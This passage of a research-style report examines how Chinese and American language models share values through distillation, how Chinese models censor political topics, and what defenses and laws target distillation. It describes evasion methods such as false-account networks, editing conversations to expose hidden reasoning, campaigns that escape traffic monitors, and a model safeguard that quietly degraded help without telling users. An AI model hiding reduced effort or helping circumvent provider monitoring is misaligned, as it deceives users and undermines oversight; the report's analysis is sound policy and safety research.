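After the rescaling, this equals the ordinary correlation between the two sets of ratings. It is 1 when the person and the model have the same relative priorities, 0 when their ratings are unrelated, and −1 when they are opposite.

On the World Values Survey, the models' similarity to American participants was 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese participants, a large gap given that the average similarity was about 0.43. The gap was 0.03 smaller for Chinese models than for American ones, or about 0.285 versus 0.315. On the moral questionnaire, the gap was about 0.175, and Haslett and colleagues detected no difference between Chinese and American models. Five models, two of them Chinese, refused to rate some World Values Survey items, such as abortion, so the comparison for that survey covers 15 models.

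Asking in Chinese or assigning a Chinese persona made the models' answers only slightly more similar to those of Chinese participants. On the World Values Survey, similarity rose by an average of 0.042 when the survey's language matched the participant's country and by 0.038 when the persona did. On the moral questionnaire, it rose by 0.017 and 0.014. Switching from English to Chinese makes a model more similar to Chinese participants and less similar to Americans, so on the World Values Survey it narrows the gap between the two similarities by about twice 0.042, or 0.08. The survey's language mattered more than the country where the model was made, but most of the gap remained.

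A few subjects account for much of the American lean. Removing the statements about care shrank the gap on the moral questionnaire by about a third. Models and Americans rated those statements highest of all, while Chinese participants gave them average ratings. On the World Values Survey, the questions that contributed most were about homosexuality, corporal punishment, casual sex and claiming government benefits without being entitled to them. Chinese models rated homosexuality as slightly more justifiable than American models did. If they had only partly copied the American models, they should have rated it as less justifiable.

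On the moral questionnaire, even the average Chinese ratings were slightly closer to individual Americans than to individual Chinese people. This can happen when Chinese participants differ more among themselves, because any single set of ratings then fits each of them less well. Part of the models' apparent closeness to Americans may therefore reflect variety among Chinese participants. Variety can't explain all of it, because each of the 20 models was closer to Americans by a much larger margin than the average Chinese ratings were.

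### Whether the surveys measure values

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, question whether researchers can learn anything precise about a model from such surveys. They gave 12 models the ten questions that place countries on the Inglehart–Welzel map. One axis runs from survival to self-expression values, the other from traditional to secular values. The ten models that answered enough questions to be placed all landed in the self-expression half, including three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and 01.AI's Yi-6B. Nguyen and Ahmad attribute this less to the models' training data than to how researchers have given the survey to models.

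They compared the noise in each model's answers with the differences between models:

noise-to-signal ratio = (variation between repeated runs + variation between rewordings) / variation between models

Suppose repeated runs vary by 0.3 points, rewordings by 0.9 and the models' average answers by 1.0. The ratio of noise to differences between models is then 0.3 plus 0.9, divided by 1.0, or 1.2. A ratio above 1 means the noise is larger than the differences the survey is supposed to detect, which was the case for 49 of 117 combinations of model and question. Making the instructions friendly or combative in tone moved one model by 2.4 units on the map, about as far as some countries are from each other. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its rating of homosexuality in 25 of 29 rewordings.

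These results make it unsafe to rank individual models, for example by claiming that Qwen is more Western than Yi. They are less of a problem for the finding that all the models cluster together, because the ratio measures how well a survey can distinguish models from each other, not from Chinese people. If every model had the same values, the variation between models would be close to zero, and the ratio would be high even if the answers were fairly steady.

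The cluster could still come from something the tests have in common. Both studies made models answer with a single number, and neither varied the wording of the questions. Nguyen and Ahmad also asked only in English and tested mostly small models, while Haslett and colleagues used other questions, asked them in Chinese as well, and averaged over 20 runs. Neither study checked whether a model's rating of divorce predicts what it tells a user who is considering one. Without that check, the surveys are weaker evidence of how models treat users than of how they answer questionnaires.

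### Studies that found Chinese values

Fenech-Borg, Lekovic-Bojovic and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Cultural Gene of Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 and Baidu's ERNIE Bot 200 prompts about individualism and hierarchy and scored the answers from −2 to 2. GPT-4 scored 1.21 for individualism and ERNIE Bot scored −0.89. In one prompt, an engineer has to choose between a personal project that could make her career and her team's deadline. GPT-4 recommended putting the project first, while ERNIE Bot told her to help the team.

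Prompts like this one resemble users' questions more than a rating scale does, but the study is weak. In the methods section, the researchers name ERNIE Bot and an Alibaba model only as examples of the kind of Chinese model they selected. They asked each question once, at a setting that makes answers vary, and the paper includes part of its literature review and its main table twice. Haslett and colleagues tested a later Baidu model, ERNIE 4.5, and its answers to the moral questionnaire leaned American.

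In *Exploring Large Language Models on Cross-Cultural Values in Connection with Training Methodology*, Kim and Baek (2024) found that Yi models matched the answers of people in non-Western countries better than most open models did. They attribute this to Yi's large share of Chinese training text. But their prompt named a country at the end ("In {Country}, Answer:"), so it partly tested whether a model knows what people there think. A model can know that many Chinese people disapprove of casual sex without expressing disapproval when it answers for itself. This may be why Yi-34B did well in Kim and Baek's test but leaned American in the one by Haslett and colleagues.

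In *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models*, a small study of DeepSeek R1, ChatGPT and Gemini, Segerer (2025) gave each model 40 short descriptions of people and asked how similar it was to them. DeepSeek identified less than the others with people who want power and achievement, which fits a common picture of collectivist culture. Segerer had also predicted that DeepSeek would put more weight on helping others, but it did not. DeepSeek's explanations suggest a different reason for its low ratings. It wrote "As an AI, I don't have personal goals", while Gemini treated its performance as a form of success and gave a higher rating. The low ratings that seemed to reflect Chinese values therefore came partly from the kind of disclaimer that is common in early ChatGPT conversations.

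Chinese models also differ from each other. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (2026) found that Qwen's answers fit published measures of Chinese culture on every dimension, while DeepSeek's acceptance of hierarchy was low, close to that of American models. The paper suggests that DeepSeek may have had international users in mind. Qwen-Max and DeepSeek-V3 both strongly resembled GPT-4o in similarity tests, so one would expect both models to lean American if American text were the main influence on values.

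### What could cause the American lean

Haslett and colleagues did not test for distillation. They mention it as a possible cause, citing OpenAI's accusations against DeepSeek, but say it would not explain why the American teacher models lean American. They suggest two other causes that could affect Chinese and American models directly. About half the text on the web is in English, and developers everywhere train assistants to be helpful, honest and harmless. Training for harmlessness could by itself raise a model's ratings of statements about care, where most of the difference on the moral questionnaire arose.

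Testing a Chinese model that bears little resemblance to American ones would be a useful check. ByteDance's Doubao is an obvious candidate because it was among the Chinese models least similar to GPT-4o, but Haslett and colleagues did not include it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also scored fairly low on similarity to GPT-4o, and both leaned American. Since both are American models, this shows only that a model can lean American without closely resembling GPT-4o.

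The two oldest Chinese models in the survey, Baichuan2-13B and Yi-34B, are more informative because they came out in 2023, before the covert large-scale querying that American agencies say began in late 2024. Both leaned American, so that querying can't have started the pattern, although the developers could have used the ChatGPT datasets that were already circulating.

To separate the explanations, researchers could train several versions of one model. They would start from a base model whose training text ends before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, which rules out most web contamination. They would then fine-tune copies on the same prompts with different answers. One copy would learn from Claude's or GPT's answers, a second from answers by Chinese writers told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and a third from Chinese writers without that instruction. Every copy would take the surveys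 in both languages and several wordings, and would also give advice in ordinary conversations. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| English-heavy web text | The base model already leans American, and one trained mostly on Chinese text leans less |
| Shared training methods | The harmlessness instruction increases the lean even when Chinese people write the answers |
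| Distillation | The lean is strongest in the copy trained on Western models' answers |
| Survey artifact | The lean shows up in ratings but not in advice, or disappears with rewording |

The effect of distillation would be the first copy's lean minus the second's. Each version would need several training runs, because random differences between runs can be large, as the experiments on deletion by AI agents showed. More than one explanation could be right.

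Fortune (2026) describes a paper in *Nature* in which researchers used part of this design to study the effect of Chinese state media, giving Meta's Llama 2 13B further training on it. Conmy's experiment, in which a Llama model learned from Qwen's answers to deny facts about China, is also similar, but it measured political honesty and used a Chinese teacher. For now, distillation is a plausible contributor to the American lean, but the surveys would probably look much the same if Chinese developers had never queried an American model.

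### Refusals on Chinese politics

Political questions produce much larger differences between Chinese and American models. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, put 145 questions to nine models, most of them 100 times each. The questions concerned events that China had censored on social media, subjects in Human Rights Watch reports, and Chinese Wikipedia pages that the government had blocked. These are the refusal rates for questions in Chinese:

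| Model | Year tested | Refused (%) |
|---|---|---|
| BaiChuan | 2023 | 60 |
| DeepSeek | 2025 | about 36 |
| Ernie Bot | 2023 | 32 |
| ChatGLM | 2023 | 10 |
| Llama2-uncensored | 2023 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2023 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 2025 | 0 |

Chinese models could refuse more often because they are less capable or because their training text lacks the information. Pan and Xu tested this with 30 less sensitive questions from the set, on subjects that people in China can discuss. The difference between Chinese and other models was much smaller on these questions, so general weakness can't fully explain the higher refusal rate. The Chinese models refused more often in Chinese than in English, but the gap between languages was much smaller than the gap between Chinese and foreign models. ChatGLM, which refused least of the four Chinese models, was based on a version from before China's rules on generative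 AI took effect in August 2023, but its academic origins may also explain why it refused less. Pan and Xu stress that their study can't prove that regulation caused the refusals.

Counting refusals misses other kinds of censorship. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10% for the GPT models. Some of the Chinese models' answers disputed the question, and others left out the main point. One described internet censorship as managing the internet "in accordance with the law". Another called the imprisoned Nobel laureate Liu Xiaobo a Japanese scientist. That error could be censorship or a mistake by a model that had learned little about him.

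*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) screened 46 models with 32 prompts on subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party and 32 matched prompts on other subjects. Most selective refusals came from Chinese models. These models refused even the plainest factual question about Tiananmen, whereas Microsoft's Phi-4 refused more often as the wording became more extreme. The political refusals depended on the topic alone, while a safety refusal usually depends on what the user wants to do. Six of eight models that answered factually in English refused or steered the answer when asked in Chinese. This language effect is stronger than the one Pan and Xu found, perhaps because the count includes steering as well as refusals.

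Overall refusal rates can hide differences in which topics models refuse. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which used material from Wikipedia, DeepSeek refused 2.5% of the time in English and 2.7% in Chinese, between GPT-5 (1.2%) and GPT-4.1 (3.9%). But DeepSeek's refusals included material on freedom of speech in China and the persecution of intellectuals. Judged by the totals alone, DeepSeek would seem to have copied a typical American level of caution.

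Political refusals in Chinese models may not all come from Chinese rules. In *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?*, the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked models for flyers and poems containing political criticism. The Board warns that many major models may pass on restrictions that particular governments favor. Refusals specific to subjects China forbids are therefore better evidence of Chinese censorship than a general reluctance to criticize leaders.

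### What China's security standard requires

China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values". Services that could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register before launch. By November 2025, 611 services had registered, according to CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), a national standard in effect since November 2025, describes how to assess such a service. Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax helped draft it, as did Beike and Fudan University, which had trained chatbots on text from OpenAI's models.

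The standard sets these conditions for training data:

- A developer must check a sample from each source, such as a website or an open dataset, before and after collecting it. If more than 5% is "illegal and unhealthy" information, the developer may not use the source. This category includes incitement to subvert the state and content that harms the national image.
- The developer must filter all training data, including data from sources that pass.
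- Each language needs several sources. A developer that needs foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard sets no ratio.
- The developer must follow the licenses of open datasets, keep records of data it collects itself, and not collect data that others have expressly forbidden it to collect.

None of these conditions mentions foreign models or training text written by another model. A dataset of Claude's programming answers could easily pass the 5% test. The standard bans collecting forbidden data, and its examples are websites that block automated collection and people who refuse to share personal information. It doesn't specify whether a company's terms of service count, so the ban may not cover distillation against Anthropic's wishes. Services should disclose which foundation model they use, although the assessment treats this as optional, and the provision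 doesn't require them to disclose whose outputs helped train that model.

Chinese regulators do not seem to object to foreign text as such. CSET's translation of an earlier draft of *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* notes that the draft required developers to include more foreign-language content. Regulators can also single out model-written text. Draft rules for AI companions require developers to assess the safety of synthetic data, according to Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*

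The standard is much more specific about a finished model's answers. A developer needs at least 500 test questions that the model should refuse and at least 500 that it should answer. The second set must cover subjects such as China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. Assessors draw at least 300 questions from each set. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer. In a separate test, at least 90% of its answers must be free of 31 listed risks.

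Because of the second set of questions, a developer can't pass by training its model to refuse everything about China. The model has to answer many political questions without producing content that harms the national image. This encourages developers to train for approved answers as well as refusals, which may partly explain the steering that researchers find. The standard suggests fine-tuning on safety examples, each of which a human reviewer must approve. A developer could have an American model draft these examples, as DeepSeek may have done when it asked Claude for censorship-safe text, but the reviewer would judge them by Chinese rules.

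### How both behaviors fit in one model

A model doesn't need a single consistent outlook to behave like a Western assistant and also refuse questions about Tiananmen. It can learn one way of answering for most prompts and another for a small group of subjects. A simplified formula shows this. Let *g*(*x*) be the probability that the model treats prompt *x* as politically forbidden. The probability of an answer *y* is then

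*P*(*y* | *x*) = *g*(*x*) · *P*_political(*y* | *x*) + (1 − *g*(*x*)) · *P*_ordinary(*y* | *x*)

Suppose *g* is 0.95 for a question about Tiananmen and 0.001 for one about divorce, and one prompt in a thousand is about a forbidden subject. The political behavior then determines about 0.2% of all answers. A test of general style or similarity to GPT-4o would hardly detect it, while a test made up of forbidden subjects would show mostly that behavior. Training on more answers from American models about programming or divorce changes the ordinary behavior but gives the model few examples of what to do when asked about Tiananmen.

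*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* supports this account: changing the language of a question changed the models' answers but not how they recognized its subject internally. A model's recognition of a subject therefore seems partly separate from its response, and a developer can change the response without erasing the model's knowledge of the subject. Conmy's small set of questions about China, which outweighed all his general ones, also suggests this.

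The value surveys mostly cover ordinary subjects. Haslett and colleagues used questions on divorce, sex and punishment partly because the World Values Survey lacked Chinese participants' answers to some questions about political regimes. Approving of divorce does not break any of the standard's listed rules, so a Chinese model can give liberal answers on such subjects even if its censorship works. Nor are its refusals to discuss Tiananmen evidence that it has Chinese views on family life.

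Even political refusals can be phrased in the usual language of an AI assistant. Pan and Xu report that ChatGLM declined one question with the words "as an AI assistant I can only provide objective information", which closely resembles the disclaimers in early ChatGPT conversations. The developer could have taken this wording from American text, directly or through the web, and applied it to subjects that ChatGPT would discuss.

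Some censorship happens outside the model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) tested eight models from Chinese developers on questions about companies' annual reports. Only 18 of 23,736 attempts ended in a refusal. All three DeepSeek models refused the same five questions about the liquor maker Kweichow Moutai, whose report quotes a speech by Xi Jinping. Moonshot's service for Kimi K2.6 refused 20 questions, six of them about Nintendo, whose report contained nothing politically sensitive. Kimi K2.6 answered all 20 when accessed through another company's service. Those 20 refusals probably came from a filter on Moonshot's service, which can block forbidden subjects without changing what the model learned from Western text.

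## Whether withholding research papers would close this route

Ball and Hackemann, an AI researcher and a political scientist, argue that published alignment research also helps governments censor chatbots. In *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026), they point out that a method for training a model to withhold bomb-making instructions works equally well for withholding a historical fact. They go through three stages at which a developer can control a model and find a censor's use for each:

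- Before training, a developer can filter the text. This takes the most computing power, but a model can't repeat what it never read. Chinese companies reportedly build keyword lists for this purpose.
- After pretraining, a developer can fine-tune the model on chosen answers and preferences. This costs less, and the changes last, although users can sometimes get around them.
- Once the model is in use, a developer can add hidden instructions or a filter. Reporters saw the Chinese model Yi-large write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal.

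Ball and Hackemann consider methods based on written rules especially easy to misuse, because a developer can edit the rules without collecting new preference data. Their examples are Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's deliberative alignment.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *May I join this diaspora dissent community lol*, raises a similar worry based on China's zero-COVID policy. It suggests that the policy ended because it cost too much, and that a government would probably find it easier to afford in 2030. The post connects this to totalitarian regimes' interest in AI and to alignment research.

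Someone persuaded by these arguments might want researchers to stop publishing alignment methods. Ball and Hackemann don't ask for that. They reject a halt to alignment research because badly aligned models also harm people, and they recommend audits, censorship tests, competition between models and franker ethics statements. The case against withholding papers runs as follows:

1. A model's outputs carry its trained conduct.
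2. A developer can get those outputs without reading research papers.
3. The conduct they carry is useful to a censor.
4. Withholding papers would therefore do little to slow censorship.

### What copied conduct is worth to a censor

In experiments, models trained on another model's outputs pick up its manner easily, its dispositions less reliably, and its refusals mainly when the training text contains some. Qwen-Max's Claude-like refusals suggest that this kind of transfer has happened in a commercial Chinese model.

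Chinese developers can also get the outputs without research papers. They have downloaded shared datasets, queried American models through false accounts and bought other people's conversations with the models. American companies can make new queries harder, but they can't take back text that is already on the web or on somebody's servers.

The claim that this conduct is useful to a censor is much weaker, because the conduct reflects what the Western developer wanted. GPT-4o refused none of the political questions in Pan and Xu's study, so a Chinese model that copied it perfectly would fail the refusal test in China's security standard. The model's politeness and capability would make a censored product more attractive, but its developer would still have to add the censorship.

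Developers don't learn how to set new rules from copied answers either. Suppose a student model has learned from 10,000 of Claude's refusals to refuse weapons questions. If the government then forbids discussion of a bank failure, those refusals won't help the developer train the model to follow the new rule.

But the developer can ask a teacher model to write or grade examples for the new rule, as DeepSeek apparently did when it had Claude write censorship-safe text. This doesn't require many examples. According to Ball and Hackemann, China's internet regulator reportedly expects companies to prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that a model must refuse. About half of those prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Claude handled 10,000 requests every 17 minutes at the average rate Anthropic reported for DeepSeek in July 2026.

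For this purpose, whether the teacher model follows instructions matters more than how it normally behaves. Claude might refuse some of the work, but a Chinese model could do it instead. Alibaba used its Qwen-max model to prepare Chinese training text in 2025. The third premise therefore holds when the teacher is instructed to produce particular text, but mostly fails when the training data is its ordinary answers.

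### What papers supply that outputs do not

To turn a collection of answers into a trained model, a developer has to know how to fine-tune on them, train a reward model and run reinforcement learning. Distillation came from published research, including the papers by Hinton and colleagues and by Kim and Rush. Even a developer that has never read a paper on alignment depends on people who have, or on software they wrote.

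The table lists what a developer needs to build an assistant that follows a censor's rules, and where to get each item. The last column compares the outputs of closed models with published work.

| Ingredient | Papers | Outputs of closed models | Open weights | People who change jobs | Role of outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example answers | Datasets released with papers | Any number, until the provider blocks the account | Any number | Advice on choosing them | Substitute |
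| Judgments of answers | Datasets such as UltraFeedback | Grades on request | Grades and token probabilities | Advice on writing criteria | Substitute |
| Training recipe | The general method, often with settings | Explanations of known methods | The result of a recipe, without its steps | Unpublished details | Complement |
| Software | Code released with papers | Code written on request | Public tools for running and training the model | Experience with large systems | Partial substitute |
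| Written rules | Western developers' principles | Drafts on request | Drafts on request | Knowledge of a company's internal rules | Complement, because the censor decides the content |

Model outputs substitute best for published research when a company needs answers and judgments. A Chinese company that can query Claude has little need for a published set of GPT-4's ratings, because it can get ratings from Claude. The same is true if it can download a strong model, which it can run without an account that a provider could close.

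American models have themselves become a source for software, as SenseTime's and Alibaba's use of Claude shows. A model can also explain methods from papers it was trained on, but its answers to customers don't reveal how its developer trained it.

Copying answers can still spare a developer from working out a training method. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that the benefits of distillation are very uneven and can be largest where a developer has no full training process for a skill. Such a developer gets the result without learning how to produce it again under different rules.

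The paper on deliberative alignment reveals more than OpenAI's model outputs do. A customer who asks one of the models a dangerous question gets a refusal, but not the written policy or the training procedure behind it. The paper describes the procedure, and a censor could use it to train a model on its own policy. The censor could also learn the idea from a former OpenAI employee, since its core fits in two sentences.

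Research on making refusals hold up under attack may be the best candidate for withholding. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's safeguards against dangerous requests almost always failed under attack, and similar attacks may defeat its political refusals. Ball and Hackemann describe a view in which jailbreaks serve as "freedom insurance", much as virtual private networks let people get around internet censorship. A method that stopped jailbreaks would help a censor remove that insurance, and developers couldn't learn the method from Claude's answers, however many they collected. But the method would make it harder to get help with weapons or cyberattacks from Chinese models, so keeping it secret would harm safety.

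How much time withholding buys depends on the next-best route. Let *t*(*i*, *r*) be the months a developer needs to get ingredient *i* by route *r*. If it works on all the ingredients at once, the project takes

*T* = max over *i* of [ min over *r* of *t*(*i*, *r*) ]

The developer uses the fastest route to each ingredient and then waits for the slowest ingredient. Suppose it needs one month to collect answers and four to get its political rules approved. It could learn the recipe in one month from a paper, or in three by hiring somebody who knows it. The project takes four months either way, so withholding the paper causes no delay. If hiring took ten months, withholding the paper would delay the project by six.

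Withholding papers now would cause almost no delay for supervised fine-tuning, preference training and ordinary distillation, because papers on these methods have been public for years. It could cause a substantial delay for a new method that few people know. Withholding would therefore change little for today's censored chatbots, which need only known methods, but that may not be true of every future paper. Access to Western model outputs is only part of the reason. If every American model went offline tomorrow, withholding papers would still change little, because Chinese developers would have old papers, open weights and skilled researchers.

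### Limiting access and detecting distillers

An American company could instead try to cut off access to its models' outputs. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, but proxy services resell access through networks of false accounts. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers. It responded with stricter checks on educational accounts, security research programs and startups, which distillers had exploited most. Those checks burden students, researchers and small companies.

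Providers also look for distillers in their traffic. *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction* (Khilar, 2026) quotes figures from one provider, which says it often bans distillation accounts within two hours and wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of legitimate accounts.

Khilar's own method uses only the times when requests arrive and answers finish. Accounts run by the same software tend to take turns in recognizable ways. Given a fifth of a campaign's accounts, the method ranked the rest above unrelated accounts 92 to 100% of the time for several kinds of campaign. However, it doesn't show why accounts share software, so it can't distinguish a campaign from a legitimate company that spreads its work over several accounts.

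In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), Khilar tested what a provider can learn from the content of requests alone. Khilar added 50 cooperating accounts to records of real chatbot users. When these accounts sent problems from a mathematics or programming dataset, the detectors flagged the campaign in 86 to 100% of weeks, with about 2% false alarms. Khilar also trained a small student model on the answers each campaign obtained. The easily detected campaign raised the student's mathematics score by 10.4 points, while campaigns that escaped every detector raised it by at most 4.4.

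Real campaigns would be harder to find. The 50 accounts made up 14 to 50% of those being monitored, and no detector worked well enough for practical use when that share was 2.5% or less. Requests relayed from real users may be impossible to tell from ordinary traffic. A customer testing a model from ten accounts can also look like a distiller.

Detecting campaigns by the content of their requests works least well for the requests that most affect a model's conduct. In Khilar's preliminary tests, the main detector flagged campaigns of mathematics problems in 93% of weeks and programming tasks in 62%, but Alpaca's general instructions in only 1%. General conversations pass on far more of an assistant's manner than mathematics does, and they resemble what ordinary customers write.

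The only published measure of how well such defenses work together for Claude is an early estimate from Anthropic. In October 2026, it estimated that new methods had cut the amount of data distillers collected by around 90 to 99%. A cut of that size would reduce the 190 million exchanges Anthropic had counted earlier in the year to between 1.9 and 19 million. That might be too few to copy Claude's programming skill, but it is far more than OpenAI needed to teach InstructGPT basic assistant behavior.

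### Hiding reasoning and altering outputs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually show users a summary of a model's reasoning instead of the full text. Anthropic also sends developers the full reasoning in encrypted form, which they return with the next request so Claude can continue from it. Some distillers edited earlier parts of a conversation to make Claude reveal this reasoning. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, the company now rejects encrypted reasoning if the conversation before it has changed. This rule applies to all accounts that use Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. For four other models, it applies to accounts opened since August 31, 2026.

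Honest developers edit conversations too, for example to shorten a long one or add a tool halfway through. They now have to either change their software or let Claude continue without its earlier reasoning. Losing that reasoning can make Claude produce much more text, which raises their costs.

Summaries may protect less than they appear to. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared small student models that learned from full reasoning with others that learned from material based on summaries. The teachers included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. After further reinforcement learning, the two groups of students did about equally well in mathematics. The students had at most 3 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for a leading company's models.

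A provider can also alter the text so that students learn less from it. Antidistillation sampling does this while the model writes. It uses a small stand-in for the student to estimate how much each possible next token would harm a student's training. If *q* is the teacher's usual probability for a token and *d* the estimated harm, the altered probability is

*q*′(token) ∝ *q*(token) · e^(*λd*)

*λ* controls the strength, and at zero nothing changes. Suppose the teacher gives two tokens probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and only the less likely one would harm a student, with *λd* = 0.5 for that token. Its weight rises to 0.4 × *e*^0.5 ≈ 0.66, so the teacher picks it 52% of the time. This makes the text worse for training a student, but it also means customers get the teacher's second choice more often.

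Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*, report that this method lowered a student's accuracy by about 40% but also lowered the teacher's by 20%. They also found that modest changes in what the student's developer can do reverse the conclusion about whether the defense works. Javaheri and colleagues found that reinforcement learning removed most of the harm at low and medium strengths, and they doubt that a provider would accept even a 10% loss in its own model's performance.

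Newer methods are meant to hinder distillation while keeping the output useful to customers. *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation* (2025) rewrites the reasoning but keeps its content readable, and it hindered student models of up to 32 billion parameters. *Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* (2026) trains a small add-on for the teacher model with the same aim.

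These defenses protect a model's reasoning but do little to hide its behavior. Its refusals, tone, layout and advice have to be visible to customers, so any useful answer also shows a student model how the assistant behaves.

Anthropic's treatment of suspected distillers has the same limit. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, Claude Fable 5 passes their requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and notifies the user. Opus 4.8's outputs may be less useful for training a model to program, but they are still written the way Claude answers.

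Fable 5 also had a hidden safeguard that made it less effective at helping to develop leading AI models, such as by building systems for pretraining, as Willison describes in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*. This was closer to withholding research, since a model's explanation of how to build such a system can partly replace a paper. Users couldn't tell whether a poor answer was a mistake or a result of the safeguard. WinBuzzer (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic apologized for making "the wrong trade-off" and said it would make the safeguard visible.

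### American rules and bills

Existing law gives American companies limited help. US copyright requires a human author, and OpenAI's terms give users ownership of the outputs. *Is AI Distillation By DeepSeek IP Theft?* (Law360, 2025) therefore considers a breach-of-contract claim more promising than a copyright infringement claim.

The main bill in Congress is the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved 43 to 0 in April, according to The Lobby's page on the bill (2026). According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026), the bill would give the government 180 days to identify foreign companies that extract the abilities of American models, along with the networks that supply their false accounts. The government would publish a list of them, and the Commerce Department would then decide whether to add them to the Entity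 List, which restricts exports of American technology to listed companies. The president could also choose to block their property.

Supporters argue that distillers risk little if they face only technical defenses. *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), also in Just Security, recommends putting the companies on the Entity List first, then sanctioning them if they continue. It acknowledges that China could retaliate by restricting exports of critical minerals. Cloud companies would have to screen more customers. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, warns that the bill could discourage legitimate research.

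Zhipu's case suggests that putting a company on the Entity List doesn't by itself stop distillation. The Commerce Department added Zhipu in January 2025 for supporting China's military modernization, and Anthropic still counted millions of exchanges between Zhipu and Claude in the summer of 2026. But Zhipu wasn't listed for distillation, so it had no prospect of escaping the penalty by no longer distilling Claude.

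By mid-October 2026, the US government had listed no company over distillation and issued no comprehensive new policy on it, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026). A bipartisan bill reported that month would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology write guidance on countering distillation, according to *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026).

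Smaller changes might help sooner. American companies hesitate to share what they know about distillers because they worry about antitrust law. Just Security suggests that regulators publish guidance on what companies may share. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a memo from the policy institute IAPS, recommends that the government address the link between distillation and access to advanced chips. Chip limits would apply even to developers that already have the text, because training on it takes computing power. But training on a small dataset about conduct takes very little computing power, so chip limits would again restrict skill more than behavior.

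### American products built on Chinese models

American companies also build on Chinese models. Airbnb's chief executive said in October 2025 that the company was "relying a lot" on Alibaba's Qwen (Washington Examiner, 2026, *House GOP launches investigation into Airbnb over use of Chinese AI models*). In April 2026 two House committees began investigating Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor, and later sought information from the delivery company DoorDash. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes several more such products by prominent American developers that summer.

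The committees' November report, published by the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), found that American businesses choose Chinese models because they are cheap, easy to adapt and nearly as good as the leading American ones. It warns that a company can download a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from, and that those products then carry the original model's training and behavior. The report also found that American firms help supply the data that trains Chinese models.

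This borrowing differs from covert querying because Alibaba and other Chinese developers publish the weights for others to use. If text from Claude helped train Qwen 3.5, as Anthropic says, an American product built on that model may have habits that began with Claude, as well as the effects of Alibaba's political training. Just Security notes that sanctions blocking a Chinese developer's property would raise hard questions for American firms whose products already depend on its models.

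Western researchers also use methods that Chinese developers publish. Javaheri and colleagues, most of them at Oxford, trained their student models with group relative policy optimization, which DeepSeek had published. Withholding Western papers would not affect methods that Chinese developers publish, and if those developers responded by withholding their own papers, Western researchers would lose access to useful work.
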